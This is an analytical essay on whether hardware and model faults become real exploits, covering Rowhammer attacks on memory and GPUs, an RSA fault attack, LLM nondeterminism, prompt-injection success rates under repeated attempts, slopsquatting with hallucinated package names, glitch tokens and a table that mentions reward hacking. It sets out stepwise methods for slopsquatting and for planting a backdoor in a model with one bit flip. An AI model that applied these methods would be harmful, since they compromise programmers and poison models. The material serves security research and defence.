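*Flip Feng Shui* (Razavi, Gras and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack from one virtual machine on another. Cloud companies run many virtual machines, which are simulated computers, for different customers on one physical machine. To save space, some systems keep a single copy of memory pages that are identical across virtual machines. The attacker finds a weak cell in his own memory and fills the page containing it with the same data as a page he expects the victim to have. Once the system merges the two pages, the victim's data sits on a cell that the attacker knows how to flip.

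Android phones don't normally merge memory pages. In *Drammer*, van der Veen, Fratantonio and colleagues (2016) got the same control through the operating system's ordinary memory allocation, using an app that needed no permissions from the user.

1. **Map.** The app takes all the large blocks of memory it can get, hammers them, and records which bits flip and whether they go from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The researchers call this step templating.
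2. **Choose.** Most flips are useless. On the phones they studied, at most about 7% of the bits in a page could serve the attack. The app picks a flip that would make a page table entry point to the very page table that contains it.
3. **Place.** The app gives back the memory around the chosen cell and uses up the other free pieces, so that the next page table has nowhere else to go.
4. **Flip again.** The app hammers the neighbouring rows and reproduces the flip it saw in the first step. It can now edit its own page table, and through it reach all of the phone's memory.

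The researchers describe the exploit as fully reliable as long as the bit flip from the first step recurs. They found flips on 17 of 21 older 32-bit phones and 1 of 6 newer 64-bit ones.

Drammer is the kind of attack the sceptic has in mind, since it wouldn't work if weak cells didn't stay weak. But it also shows that repeatability depends partly on what the attacker knows. Flips look erratic to an attacker who hammers at random. After an hour of mapping the same chip, the attacker has a list of cells that flip fairly reliably when hammered, although the hardware hasn't changed.

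### One faulty signature

The RSA signature scheme, which computers use to prove that a message or software update is genuine, can fail after a single error. Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published an attack that exploits this in 1997, and Arjen Lenstra simplified it.

An RSA key starts from two secret prime numbers. Real ones have hundreds of digits, but 5 and 11 will do here. Their product, *N* = 55, is public, and so is an exponent, *e* = 3. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, dividing by 55, and seeing whether the remainder is the message. For the message 2, the correct signature is 18, since 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2.

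To produce the 18, the signer raises 2 to a private exponent, here 27, and takes the remainder on division by 55. Many programs save time by doing this calculation separately for each prime and then combining the results. Suppose something, such as a cosmic ray or a voltage spike, causes an error in the calculation for 5.

| | Half for 5 | Half for 11 | Combined signature | Remainder of its cube on division by 55 |
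|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 7 | 18 | 2 |
| Faulty | 4 | 7 | 29 | 24 |

The attacker receives the signature 29 and knows that the message was 2. He calculates 29³ − 2 = 24,387 and looks for the greatest common divisor of that number and 55, which a computer can find quickly even for enormous numbers:

gcd(29³ − 2, 55) = 11

He has found one of the secret primes, and 55 ÷ 11 gives him the other. With both, he can compute the private exponent and sign any message.

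This works because only one half went wrong. The half for 11 is correct, so the cube of the signature minus the message, 29³ − 2, is still a multiple of 11. The half for 5 is wrong, so 29³ − 2 isn't a multiple of 5. The particular error doesn't matter, since the same calculation would also have produced 11 if the faulty half had come out as 0, 1 or 2. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton's original version also required a correct signature on the same message (subtracting the two signatures gives 29 − 18 = 11). Lenstra saw that the faulty signature alone is enough if the attacker knows the message.

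So an exploit does not always need a repeatable fault. In this case the attacker does not need repetition because he can confirm his success by dividing *N* by the factor he has calculated, and because the key will be as useful next year as on the day of the fault. The signer can defend against the attack with little computation by checking each signature before sending it, and would notice that 29 gives 24 instead of 2.

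Some failures of language models have both features. If the tenant's assistant sends his bank statement to the landlord once, it doesn't matter that it would refuse the next ten times. If a model recites a password from its training data, an attacker can try it on the account and see whether it works. Other failures lack these features. When a spam filter misses a message by chance, the spammer gets one message through but doesn't learn how to get a million more through.

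### Why the same question gets different answers

Language models do vary from one run to the next, for reasons that matter to an attacker in different ways.

Most of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. For each next token, the model assigns probabilities to a set of candidates, and the software around it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely candidates are drawn. If one candidate has odds of 9 to 1 over another at temperature 1, the odds become 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 3 to 1 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest candidate, so the answer should be the same every time.

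LLM inference usually isn't deterministic, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits for each number. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250. The order in which a computer adds numbers can therefore change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1.

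Horace He and his colleagues at the lab found that the same prompt can get different answers because the batch size varies. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums, which can slightly change the results. A common theory had blamed the many processors in a graphics chip for finishing in an unpredictable order and so adding things up differently each time. But given exactly the same set of requests, the server software does the same sums in the same order. A customer can't see how busy the server is, so the tiny differences look random to them. When two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide between them, and the two answers diverge from there.

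To measure the effect, the team asked Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Attackers rarely need a model to repeat a particular text. They need it to call a certain tool or write a certain name, and output to which the model assigns a very high probability will appear in almost every version. The sceptic would be right if an exploit had to reproduce the same thousand tokens, since even the most common text appeared less than 8% of the time. The result comes from one prompt about a famous man and one model, so the 99.2% is weak evidence of how often any given quirk would recur.

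The variation can also be removed. After the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with its own version. Developers have good reasons to want identical outputs, including easier debugging. But an attack that worked once on a given input would then work every time on that input, so engineers are trying to remove the randomness that the sceptic's argument depends on.

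Changes to the model itself are better evidence for the sceptic, since a provider can remove a quirk for all its users at once, as with ChatGPT's repeated word. Customers may not know that the model has changed. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested what the Chinese company DeepSeek offered as "deepseek-chat", nominally its model V3.2. Some technical data returned in the same period named a different model, V4 Flash, so he can't be sure he tested a single model throughout.

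### What repeated tries can buy

An attacker who can't trigger a quirk at will may still be able to keep trying. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries don't affect one another. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tries in a row all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 299 tries |
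|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A quirk that appears once in a hundred tries can still be exploited by someone who can make 299 tries, the smallest number that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Feynman question produced "New York City" eight times in 1,000, so someone who needed that answer would have to ask 373 times for the same chance.

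The formula is also useful for interpreting test results. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successes in 949 prompt-injection cases against GPT-5.5. If the true success rate were 0.3% and all the cases were equally hard, which is a simplification, a test of that size would still record no successes about one time in 17. An attacker facing the same rate would need about 1,000 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. So a test of that size with no successes is good evidence that an attacker with ten tries would fail, but poor evidence that one with several thousand would fail.

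The formula's weak point is its assumption that the tries are independent. Suppose each try succeeds 2% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half. The average chance per try is still 1%, but 299 tries against a randomly chosen target have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one success, because more tries don't help against the second half. In general, if targets differ and the attacker doesn't know which is which, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the chance that repeated tries will succeed.

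Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how repeated attempts raise an attacker's success rate. In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, about 18% of prompt injections succeeded on the first attempt and about 79% within 200 attempts. With safeguards on, 57% succeeded within 200. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, 86% would succeed within ten attempts and nearly all long before 200. The shortfall suggests that some of the test scenarios resisted nearly everything. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6, and the rates for its current models may be quite different. The comparison between one attempt and 200 is still useful to defenders, because the first-attempt rate alone badly understates the risk from a persistent attacker, and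 extrapolating from it as if attempts were independent overstates that risk.

The number of tries may also be limited. If a service locks an account after ten failures, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of succeeding before the lock. Such limits usually apply to each target separately, though, and many criminals will accept any victim. If an attacker sends one malicious email to each of 1,000 companies, and each email has a 1% chance of working, the attacker can expect ten successes, and no company sees more than one attempt.

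Then there are failures that give the attacker away. If each failed try has a probability *a* of alerting the defender, who then puts a stop to the attack, the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

If each try has a 1% chance of succeeding and each failure has a 5% chance of raising the alarm, the attacker succeeds before the alarm is raised only about 17% of the time, even with unlimited tries. If the two chances are equal, the attacker succeeds about half the time. This is a real obstacle for the landlord, whose tenant may become suspicious after dozens of emails about the boiler. It matters much less to an attacker who can practise in private. For example, researchers looking for memorized text can generate hundreds of thousands of samples from a downloaded model without anyone seeing the failures.

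### Package names that don't exist

The best test of the objection is the fourth quirk listed at the start, a model telling a programmer to install software that doesn't exist, because researchers have measured how often it recurs.

Programmers usually build on ready-made code, which they download as packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A short command with the package's name downloads it, and installing it can run code that its publisher chose. Anyone with an email address can register, and Churilov notes that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

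When a model writes a program, it often says which packages to install, and some of the names are invented. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Half the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Of the 2.23 million package names in the samples, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from copies of two package registries' lists, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

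Most of those names didn't come from an install command. Only 7% of the outputs contained one, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code would need and which ones the original task called for. A programmer whose code won't run might well ask the same thing, but the rates describe that programmer better than one who simply copies the code and runs it.

To find out whether the invented names were random, the team took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back all ten times. In 39% it never came back, and in the remaining 18% it came back between one and nine times. If each name had had an even chance of returning on every query, only about one in a thousand would have come back all ten times. The model produces one large group of names dependably and produced another large group once by accident,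 so an average repeat rate would describe neither group.

Lower temperatures reduced the number of invented names but did not eliminate them, because the names that recur reliably are often the model's most likely output. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the same pattern in Python code from eight models. With ordinary settings, 24.7% of names were invented, compared with 19.3% when the software always chose the most likely token. Supplying the models with retrieved information lowered the rate to 11.5%. The direction of these changes is more informative than the rates themselves, which are far higher than a programmer would see in a leading product because some of the models were very small, including one that invented nearly half of the names it gave.

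An attacker can exploit the dependable names in a way that security people call slopsquatting.

1. **Collect.** He puts common programming questions to the models that programmers use and checks every package name against the registry. Churilov estimates that a sweep on the scale of his own study costs about $1,160.
2. **Sort.** He repeats the questions and keeps the invented names that come back. This is the same work as mapping weak cells, and he does it on his own account, where failures cost him almost nothing.
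3. **Register.** He publishes a package under one of those names, with malicious code in it.
4. **Wait.** A programmer somewhere asks a similar question, gets the name and runs the install command. The attacker's code then runs with whatever authority the programmer has on that machine, which may include passwords and the keys to a company's own software.

Until an attacker registers the invented package name, it is only a nuisance, because the install command fails. Registering the name lets the attacker put a package there, much as the Rowhammer attacker had to get a page table onto the weak cell. It also defeats the obvious precaution of checking whether the package exists.

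The attacker can also leave the tries that count to the victims. If a name appears in one of every hundred answers to a popular question, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 299 people who ask it will be given the name. Because every request comes from an honest customer, the attacker doesn't run into limits on tries or cause suspicious failures. If enough people ask, the attack can therefore work with names that recur much less often than the bit flips in a Rowhammer exploit need to.

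Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names, about the same as the best commercial models two years earlier. Spracklen and colleagues had found that 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model, which would limit an attacker to that model's users. But Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several companies. About half of those names were a single character away from a real package. Providers keep replacing their models, as the sceptic points out, but these replacements make many of the same mistakes. The true rates may be somewhat higher than he measured, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the newer models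 may have trained on them.

### The search for a real attack

Slopsquatting is possible because models invent the same package names repeatedly. It is harder to establish whether anyone has carried it out, because a malicious package registered under an invented name looks like any other, and there is rarely a record of why the attacker chose the name.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist under that name. In an early test, he registered the name with a harmless package. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, it had 30,000 downloads in three months of early 2024. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 for about the same period, and adds that nobody knows how many came from generated code and how many from bad advice on forums or people's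 own mistakes. Hugging Face, the company whose tool the name suggests, had used the package in one of its own projects.

In October 2025 the security firm Koi Security (2025) described 126 malicious npm packages, with more than 86,000 installs in total, that stole programmers' passwords and access keys. It named the campaign PhantomRaven and said that the attacker had picked names that models make up. The theft is well documented, but Koi Security reports no test in which a model produced any of the names. It argues from resemblance, for example that "unused-imports" is a plausible shortening of a real package called eslint-plugin-unused-imports. People shorten that name too, and ESLint, the tool the package is for, accepts the short form in its settings files. Other names on the list, such as "crowdstrike" and "airbnb-scraper", look more like attempts to pass for a well-known company's software.

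Endor Labs (2026), another security firm, traced 88 more packages to the same operation, published between November 2025 and February 2026. It later added a note to its account which, according to an article reposted on longform.social, relayed a claim that a known security researcher had produced the packages as an experiment. The claim may be false, and collecting people's credentials would be unusual for an experiment. Still, such confusion is common. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, estimates that researchers hunting for bounties produced between 25% and 41% of the packages that entered a major public database from October 2024 to January 2025. It also cites Events Channel, a package with 168,000 downloads, as an example of an invented name that somebody has weaponized.

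Churilov's data come closer to a confirmed case, because he recorded the invented names before anybody registered them. In April 2026 he listed 2,282 names that models had produced and that didn't exist in the registries. By November, people had registered 25 of them, about 1%. One of the 25 carried malware, which npm removed. He didn't inspect most of the others, and he doesn't guess why people registered the names, since defenders also reserve names to stop attackers from using them. There is no evidence that the person behind the malicious package got the name from a model, or that any victim did.

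He also accidentally tested whether attackers read such research. His list of names that all the models invented was public for about six months, and those names were no more likely to be registered than comparable ones he had not published, though the numbers were so small that only a large effect would have shown up. More worryingly, at least 23 of the names his models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had already taken down. If a registry allows one of those names to be used again, the models will still be recommending it.

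The nearest miss on record didn't require a model to repeat its error. Eriksen (2026) reported in January, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, that 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub contained the name of a package that had never existed, react-codeshift. A model had made up the name once, in a file of instructions for AI agents, and people had copied the file, adapted it and translated it into Japanese without checking the name. Eriksen registered the name before anyone else did and left the package empty. Downloads began anyway, some of them from agents following the instructions.

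## How many faults ever become exploits?

Histories of computer security include Rowhammer because researchers built an exploit on it. They will probably never mention react-codeshift, because Eriksen claimed it before a criminal did. Since they leave out faults that never became exploits, they can't show how often a fault becomes one.

Suppose chip makers find 1,000 odd faults in a decade. The list of famous cases will be longer if attackers can exploit 300 of them than if they can exploit five, but either way it will contain only exploited faults. Someone who knows only that list can't tell a rate of 30% from one of 0.5%. Working out the rate takes a list that somebody drew up before knowing which faults could be exploited.

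The answer also depends on what counts as an exploit. By one standard, Rowhammer became one in March 2015, when Seaborn and Dullien had a program that used it to take over a real laptop. A stricter standard would require that someone had used it against a victim.

### Rowhammer outside the laboratory

By 2020 researchers had published Rowhammer exploits for every main type of computer memory, but *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* (2020), a study of the threat to cloud companies, found no evidence of an attack in practice. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) still reported no known case outside academia. It reviewed 32 papers, with 48 experiments, for reasons why the results might not carry over to ordinary computers. It found that researchers had tested too few memory modules, assumed attackers were more powerful than real ones are, and set up unlikely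 scenarios. In 2026 the technology journalist Daniel Sims (*New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*) wrote that there were still no reports of Rowhammer in the wild.

Rowhammer, the standard example of a reliability fault that became an exploit, has no known victims after more than a decade. This gives the sceptic some support, but only some, because memory makers spent those years adding defences and we can't know what would have happened without them. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since a bit flipped by an attacker looks much like one flipped by chance. The most likely explanation is that criminals have little reason to hammer memory for hours when they can get a password with a convincing email.

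### Why most finds might fail

The LessWrong user lc, whose post *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends demanding a proof of concept, thinks finds like Rowhammer usually fail in practice because of some small technical detail that most people in security have never heard of. Engineers at cloud companies such as Amazon chose many of those details with attackers in mind. People who plan an attack on paper tend to imagine a defender who does nothing, so beginners are surprised at how often their attacks almost work.

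lc also thinks the incentives favour alarm. A researcher who warns of a new attack may get a budget, and a journalist gets a story, but neither gets anything from an explanation of why the attack won't work. Without working demonstrations to keep them honest, researchers begin "seeing ghosts", a chess player's term for worrying about threats that aren't on the board.

The post illustrates the rule with an invented conversation about fingerd, a network service that a self-spreading program attacked in 1988, taking down much of the early internet. A party guest warns fingerd's programmer that the language C lets a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved, and supposes that an attacker could overwrite the program's own code. The programmer makes the code read-only, and both are satisfied. In a second version, the programmer insists on a demonstration. After eight weeks of work,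 the guest discovers that the first idea was wrong. The working attack sends too much text, hides instructions in the surplus, and overwrites the address that tells the program where to continue. It doesn't change the program's code, so making that code read-only would not have stopped it.

In lc's version the internet still goes down the second time, because the attacker finds a cleverer route, but the defenders have at least been working on a real problem. The story can also be used against the rule. The guest was right that C was dangerous and wrong only about how, so a programmer who refused to listen until he saw a demonstration would have ignored a true warning for eight weeks. The rule is a good test of a claim that a particular hole exists, but it doesn't support a vendor's claim that there are none.

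lc gives no count of failed finds either, so "usual" is an experienced person's impression, as Seaborn and Dullien's "often" was on the other side. In *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) give some figures for Rowhammer. They handed out thousands of USB sticks, mainly at conferences and other events, with software that tried to hammer the owner's computer without expert help. Between the end of 2024 and June 2025 they received results from 822 machines.

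The software had to work out how each machine spreads addresses over its memory chips, because hammering requires two rows in the same bank and manufacturers don't publish the layout. It succeeded on 371 machines, or 45%, and flipped bits on 93, or 11% of all machines tested. Earlier tests on small collections of hardware found flips in 18% to 100% of the modules or laptops.

A flipped bit is also only the first step in an exploit. Every tool that worked well on DDR4, a common recent type of memory, needed the operating system to allocate memory in one-gigabyte blocks. The researchers had set up their USB system to do that, but an ordinary program on somebody else's computer usually can't get such blocks. The machines also belonged to volunteers, and people who pick up a Rowhammer test at a conference may not own typical computers.

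These results suggest that lc is right about the small details. Few of them are deliberate defences, though, and the accidental ones protect a machine only until someone works around them. *FLIPPYRAM* mostly blames the undocumented layouts and tools that work on only some processors, and estimates that better tools could raise the share of vulnerable machines to between 20% and 40%. It considers 10% to 20% already enough to interest criminals.

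### Crashes that count as vulnerabilities

Browser makers sometimes treat a bug as a vulnerability without a proof of concept. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, often fixes crashes that show signs of memory corruption, meaning that the program has written data where it shouldn't. Mozilla presumes in its security notices that, with enough effort, an attacker could use at least some of these bugs to run code. It therefore handles them as vulnerabilities, although nobody has exploited them and perhaps nobody could.

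Mozilla has reason to presume that some bugs in a batch of memory-corruption crashes are exploitable, because attackers have used such bugs to take control of machines thousands of times. The presumption is modest, since it applies to the batch and not to each bug. If only 3% of such crashes were exploitable, a batch of 30 would still contain at least one exploitable bug about 60% of the time (1 − 0.97³⁰). It also adds little work, because Mozilla's developers have to fix the crashes anyway, and the same fixes remove any exploits.

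A mathematical argument can also justify such a presumption, even without a long record of exploits. In 2006 cryptographers held a conference on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, when the best demonstration was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 and 5. If they had strictly required a proof of concept, they would have had no reason to meet. But they had a mathematical argument that a large enough quantum computer would break RSA, so they knew what the missing demonstration would look like.

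Machine learning has no theory of that kind to separate exploitable quirks from harmless ones, but it has the beginnings of a record for two quirks. Prompt injection has repeatedly led to data leaks in products where a model could read strangers' text and send data out. Anyone who ships another product of that design should assume that it leaks. Researchers have also extracted memorized text from GPT-2, ChatGPT and several later models, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails should assume that some of the emails can be recovered.

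No similar record of exploitation exists for the wrong answers and odd phrasing that make up most complaints about chatbots. Calling all of these things quirks wrongly suggests that the harmless ones share prompt injection's record. Presuming that quirks are exploitable would also take more work than Mozilla's presumption does, since a developer can seldom remove a model's unwanted behavior by correcting a line of code.

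### A list from 2019

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard, listed model failures before anyone knew how most of them would turn out. It sorted them into those that an attacker causes on purpose and those that happen without an attacker. It listed six of the second kind and classed all six as threats to the system's safety. The paper's descriptions of these six appear below, each with the best evidence that an outsider has since made use of the failure.

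| Unintended failure | What goes wrong | Has an attacker used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system trained with rewards earns them in a way its designers didn't intend | No well-documented case |
| Side effects | A system does damage on the way to its goal, like a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box | No well-documented case |
| Distributional shift | A system fails in conditions unlike those of its training | Only in a game, where a program beat KataGo by leading it into unfamiliar positions |
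| Natural adversarial examples | A system gets some ordinary, unaltered inputs wrong, and a search can find them | As a proof of concept. The attack on Proofpoint's spam filter was a close relative, since it looked for emails that the filter would misjudge |
| Common corruption | Blur, noise, tilting or zooming defeats a system that recognizes images | Yes. Pirates and phishers alter pictures to get past filters |
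| Incomplete testing | The designers never tried the system in realistic conditions | Impossible to count, since almost every exploit of a finished product fits |

One, two or three of the six failures became exploits, depending on how strictly one counts, but none of these figures is a useful rate. Each of the six is a broad category containing many separate faults. Six is also too few to estimate a rate from. If the true rate were one in ten, a list of six would contain no exploited failures about 53% of the time.

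In the two categories without a case, a system pursues a goal badly and an outsider has no obvious role. The categories with some evidence of use all involve inputs that the system misreads, and an outsider can often choose the input. This difference seems more informative than the number of categories in each group.

The list would also have been a poor guide because it omits the two quirks with the clearest route to an exploit. Models sometimes invent facts, including package names that attackers can register, and they sometimes mistake text for an instruction.

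Some failures appear in both halves of the taxonomy under different names. A tilted photograph is a common corruption if the camera slipped and a perturbation attack if somebody tilted it to fool the model, though the model makes the same mistake. Of the eleven intentional attacks, Siva Kumar and colleagues marked seven as involving no access violation in the traditional sense, because the attacker sends queries just as any customer would. Anyone who counts only access breaches as exploits will therefore find a much lower rate than someone who counts any deliberate use.

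### Glitch tokens

A quirk that looks well suited to attacks became widely known in 2023. Before training a language model, developers fix a vocabulary of tokens, often by counting which strings are common in a large collection of text. If they then train the model on different text, a few tokens may hardly ever appear in it, and training barely adjusts the numbers that represent them. One such token was the username of a prolific Reddit user. When people asked some older OpenAI models to repeat it, the models wrote an unrelated word or gave an evasive reply.

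Sander Land and Max Bartolo's 2024 paper *Fishing for Magikarp* presents a method for finding these glitch tokens automatically. The method selects tokens whose weights resemble those of tokens known to be unused, then tests them by prompting the model with them. Land and Bartolo found glitch tokens in many models, so the cause is a common step in how developers build models.

Glitch tokens have a trigger that anyone can repeat, which the sceptic says most quirks lack, but no well-known exploit uses one. The odd answer goes to the person who typed the token and contains nobody else's data. An intruder might put a glitch token in a file name, hoping that the model reading the security logs would garble the name in its report. By lc's standard, this attack is speculation until somebody makes it work. Developers can also prevent the fault by removing unused tokens before training or by teaching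 the model to handle them, so the opportunity to exploit it is shrinking.

### What attackers use instead

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, compares research on attacking machine learning with what attackers do. Researchers usually make adversarial examples by computing gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use much simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against more elaborate ones. In one of their case studies, attackers got phishing pages past a commercial detector that examined how pages looked, using tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

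The paper counts against the attacks that fill academic conferences, and it is usually read as supporting the sceptic. But it also describes an ordinary fault becoming an exploit. Blurred pictures were on the 2019 list as a common weakness of image recognition, which engineers knew as a quality problem. The phishers used that weakness to cross a trust boundary, and they needed no mathematics because it was so easy to trigger.

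Observed attacks are a biased sample too, because security companies see only what their products record, and crude tricks are easier to recognize afterwards than subtle ones. The paper also dates from before companies widely connected language models to email and files, so it has little bearing on prompt injection.

### Bit flips inside a model

In 2025 two teams used Rowhammer to change model weights in memory. Neither attack relies on a quirk, but both are useful here because the teams said how practical they thought their attacks were.

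In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) hammered the memory of three types of NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They spent about 30 hours on each memory bank and found eight bit flips across four banks of the A6000, and none in the other two GPUs.

One bit flip could be enough to ruin a model's accuracy. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the remaining digits. A weight of 0.5 has the exponent 01110, which is 14 in decimal and stands for 2¹⁴⁻¹⁵. If the first of those five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2³⁰⁻¹⁵ = 32,768. According to Lin and colleagues' slides, a flip of this kind cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%, about what guessing among 1,000 categories would score. They needed fewer than ten tries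 on randomly chosen weights.

The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible when cloud customers take turns on one chip. The victim's model must also be placed on a weak memory cell, and the GPU's error correction must be off. The paper's title calls the attack practical. Saileshwar told the University of Toronto (*How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*) that hammering a GPU was "like hammering blind", and the team nearly gave up before it saw a bit flip. According to the university, the risk is to people who run shared cloud services, not to home or office users. The attack crosses a trust boundary, since one customer damages another's data, but it achieves only sabotage, and an operator will probably notice if a classifier suddenly gets everything wrong.

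The other attack, OneFlip, is harder to notice. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, flipped one bit to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Earlier attacks of this type needed tens or hundreds of flips, which Li and colleagues considered infeasible.

1. **Choose a bit.** The attacker studies a copy of the model on his own computer and looks for a weight that one flip would change greatly without harming the model's ordinary answers.
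2. **Make a trigger.** He calculates a faint pattern that strongly excites the part of the network connected to that weight. He blends the pattern Δ into a picture *x* with the formula *x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ. The mask *m* sets how much of the pattern shows at each point, so that where *m* is 0 the picture stays as it was.
3. **Flip the bit.** He uses Rowhammer on the machine where the victim's copy is running.
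4. **Show the trigger.** A face-recognition system might then take anybody in a certain pair of glasses for the company's chief executive.

Unlike GPUHammer, OneFlip could be useful to an attacker if the model controls access to something. The attacker must know the model's weights and run code on the same physical machine. The paper concludes that "the practical risk remains low". Qiang Zeng, who led the team, later told SecurityWeek (*OneFlip*) that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources who meets both conditions. He thinks the first is easy to meet because large companies publish or sell many models, and that an attacker can meet the second on shared cloud machines.

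The two statements are compatible, since one is about attackers in general and the other is about an attacker who has already overcome the main obstacles. The article also calls flipping a chosen bit with Rowhammer "relatively easy", which is hard to accept because automated tools flipped at least one bit on only 11% of volunteers' machines.

### The year the defence failed

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by recommending that users turn on error correction, which can slow the GPU by up to 10%. The GPU then stores an extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets it repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but if three flip, it may "repair" the block to a wrong value.

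This was a good defence against GPUHammer because it was so unlikely that two flips would share a block. If *n* flips land at random among *B* blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2*B*

For GPUHammer's eight flips in half a gigabyte, or about 33.6 million blocks, the chance that two flips land in the same block is less than one in a million. But that chance grows with the square of the number of flips, so a better way of hammering could raise it abruptly. GPUHammer warned in 2025 that more flips might overwhelm error correction.

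The same group, with a fourth member, produced those flips a year later. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare their results with those of four earlier attacks on the same A6000:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Gained higher privileges, with a protection for main memory turned off |
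| GPUBreach | 45 | Took control of the whole system |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Gained higher privileges, with the same protection turned off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Gained higher privileges with error correction on |

*GPUBreach* (2026) contains a good example of the small details that lc's argument depends on. Its attack targeted the GPU's page tables and could not have worked if NVIDIA's software had kept them in a separate region of memory. The researchers modified the GPU's driver to print the tables' locations and found a way to reach them. Nobody outside NVIDIA could have known without looking that the memory layout allowed this.

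GPUThor's improvement came from timing. The memory chips guard against flips by refreshing the neighbours of any row that a program opens unusually often. Earlier attackers hid the rows they were hammering among decoys and opened all of them equally often, which wasted much of the available time. Lin and colleagues found that the chips do this only about once in every 72 refresh commands, and opened the hammered rows far more often than the decoys. On the A5000, a related GPU, they got 94,388 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte with error correction off. The formula predicts about 265 pairs of flips in the same block, and they counted 306 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

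With error correction on, the A6000 had about one error an hour that it could detect but not repair. The GPU then shuts down and somebody has to reset it, so the attack is easy to notice. But during the roughly 10 milliseconds the shutdown takes, the attacker's program can still use the corrupted data. This was enough for the team to gain higher privileges on a machine set up as NVIDIA recommends.

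In just over a year, a fault that spoiled image classifiers under favourable conditions became one that defeats the main recommended defence. lc's rule worked at each step, since each team produced a working demonstration. A forecast based on the first demonstration's limits would have been wrong, because those limits changed.

These attacks still have no victims. OneFlip's code is public, and the Toronto team planned to publish GPUHammer's in August 2025. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) gives 15 November as the release date for GPUThor's code and says that NVIDIA had no patch in September. Published code removes some of the obstacles that stop an amateur, but the attacker still needs a program running on the victim's GPU, and someone with that much access to a company may have easier ways to steal from it.

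## Does the comparison need an outside attacker?

A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory at random. Seaborn and Dullien could choose which bit to flip, because their program searched until it found a weak cell that suited the attack. In every exploit described so far, a person was behind that choice. Prompt injection relies on the model's authority, but an outsider still supplies the text.

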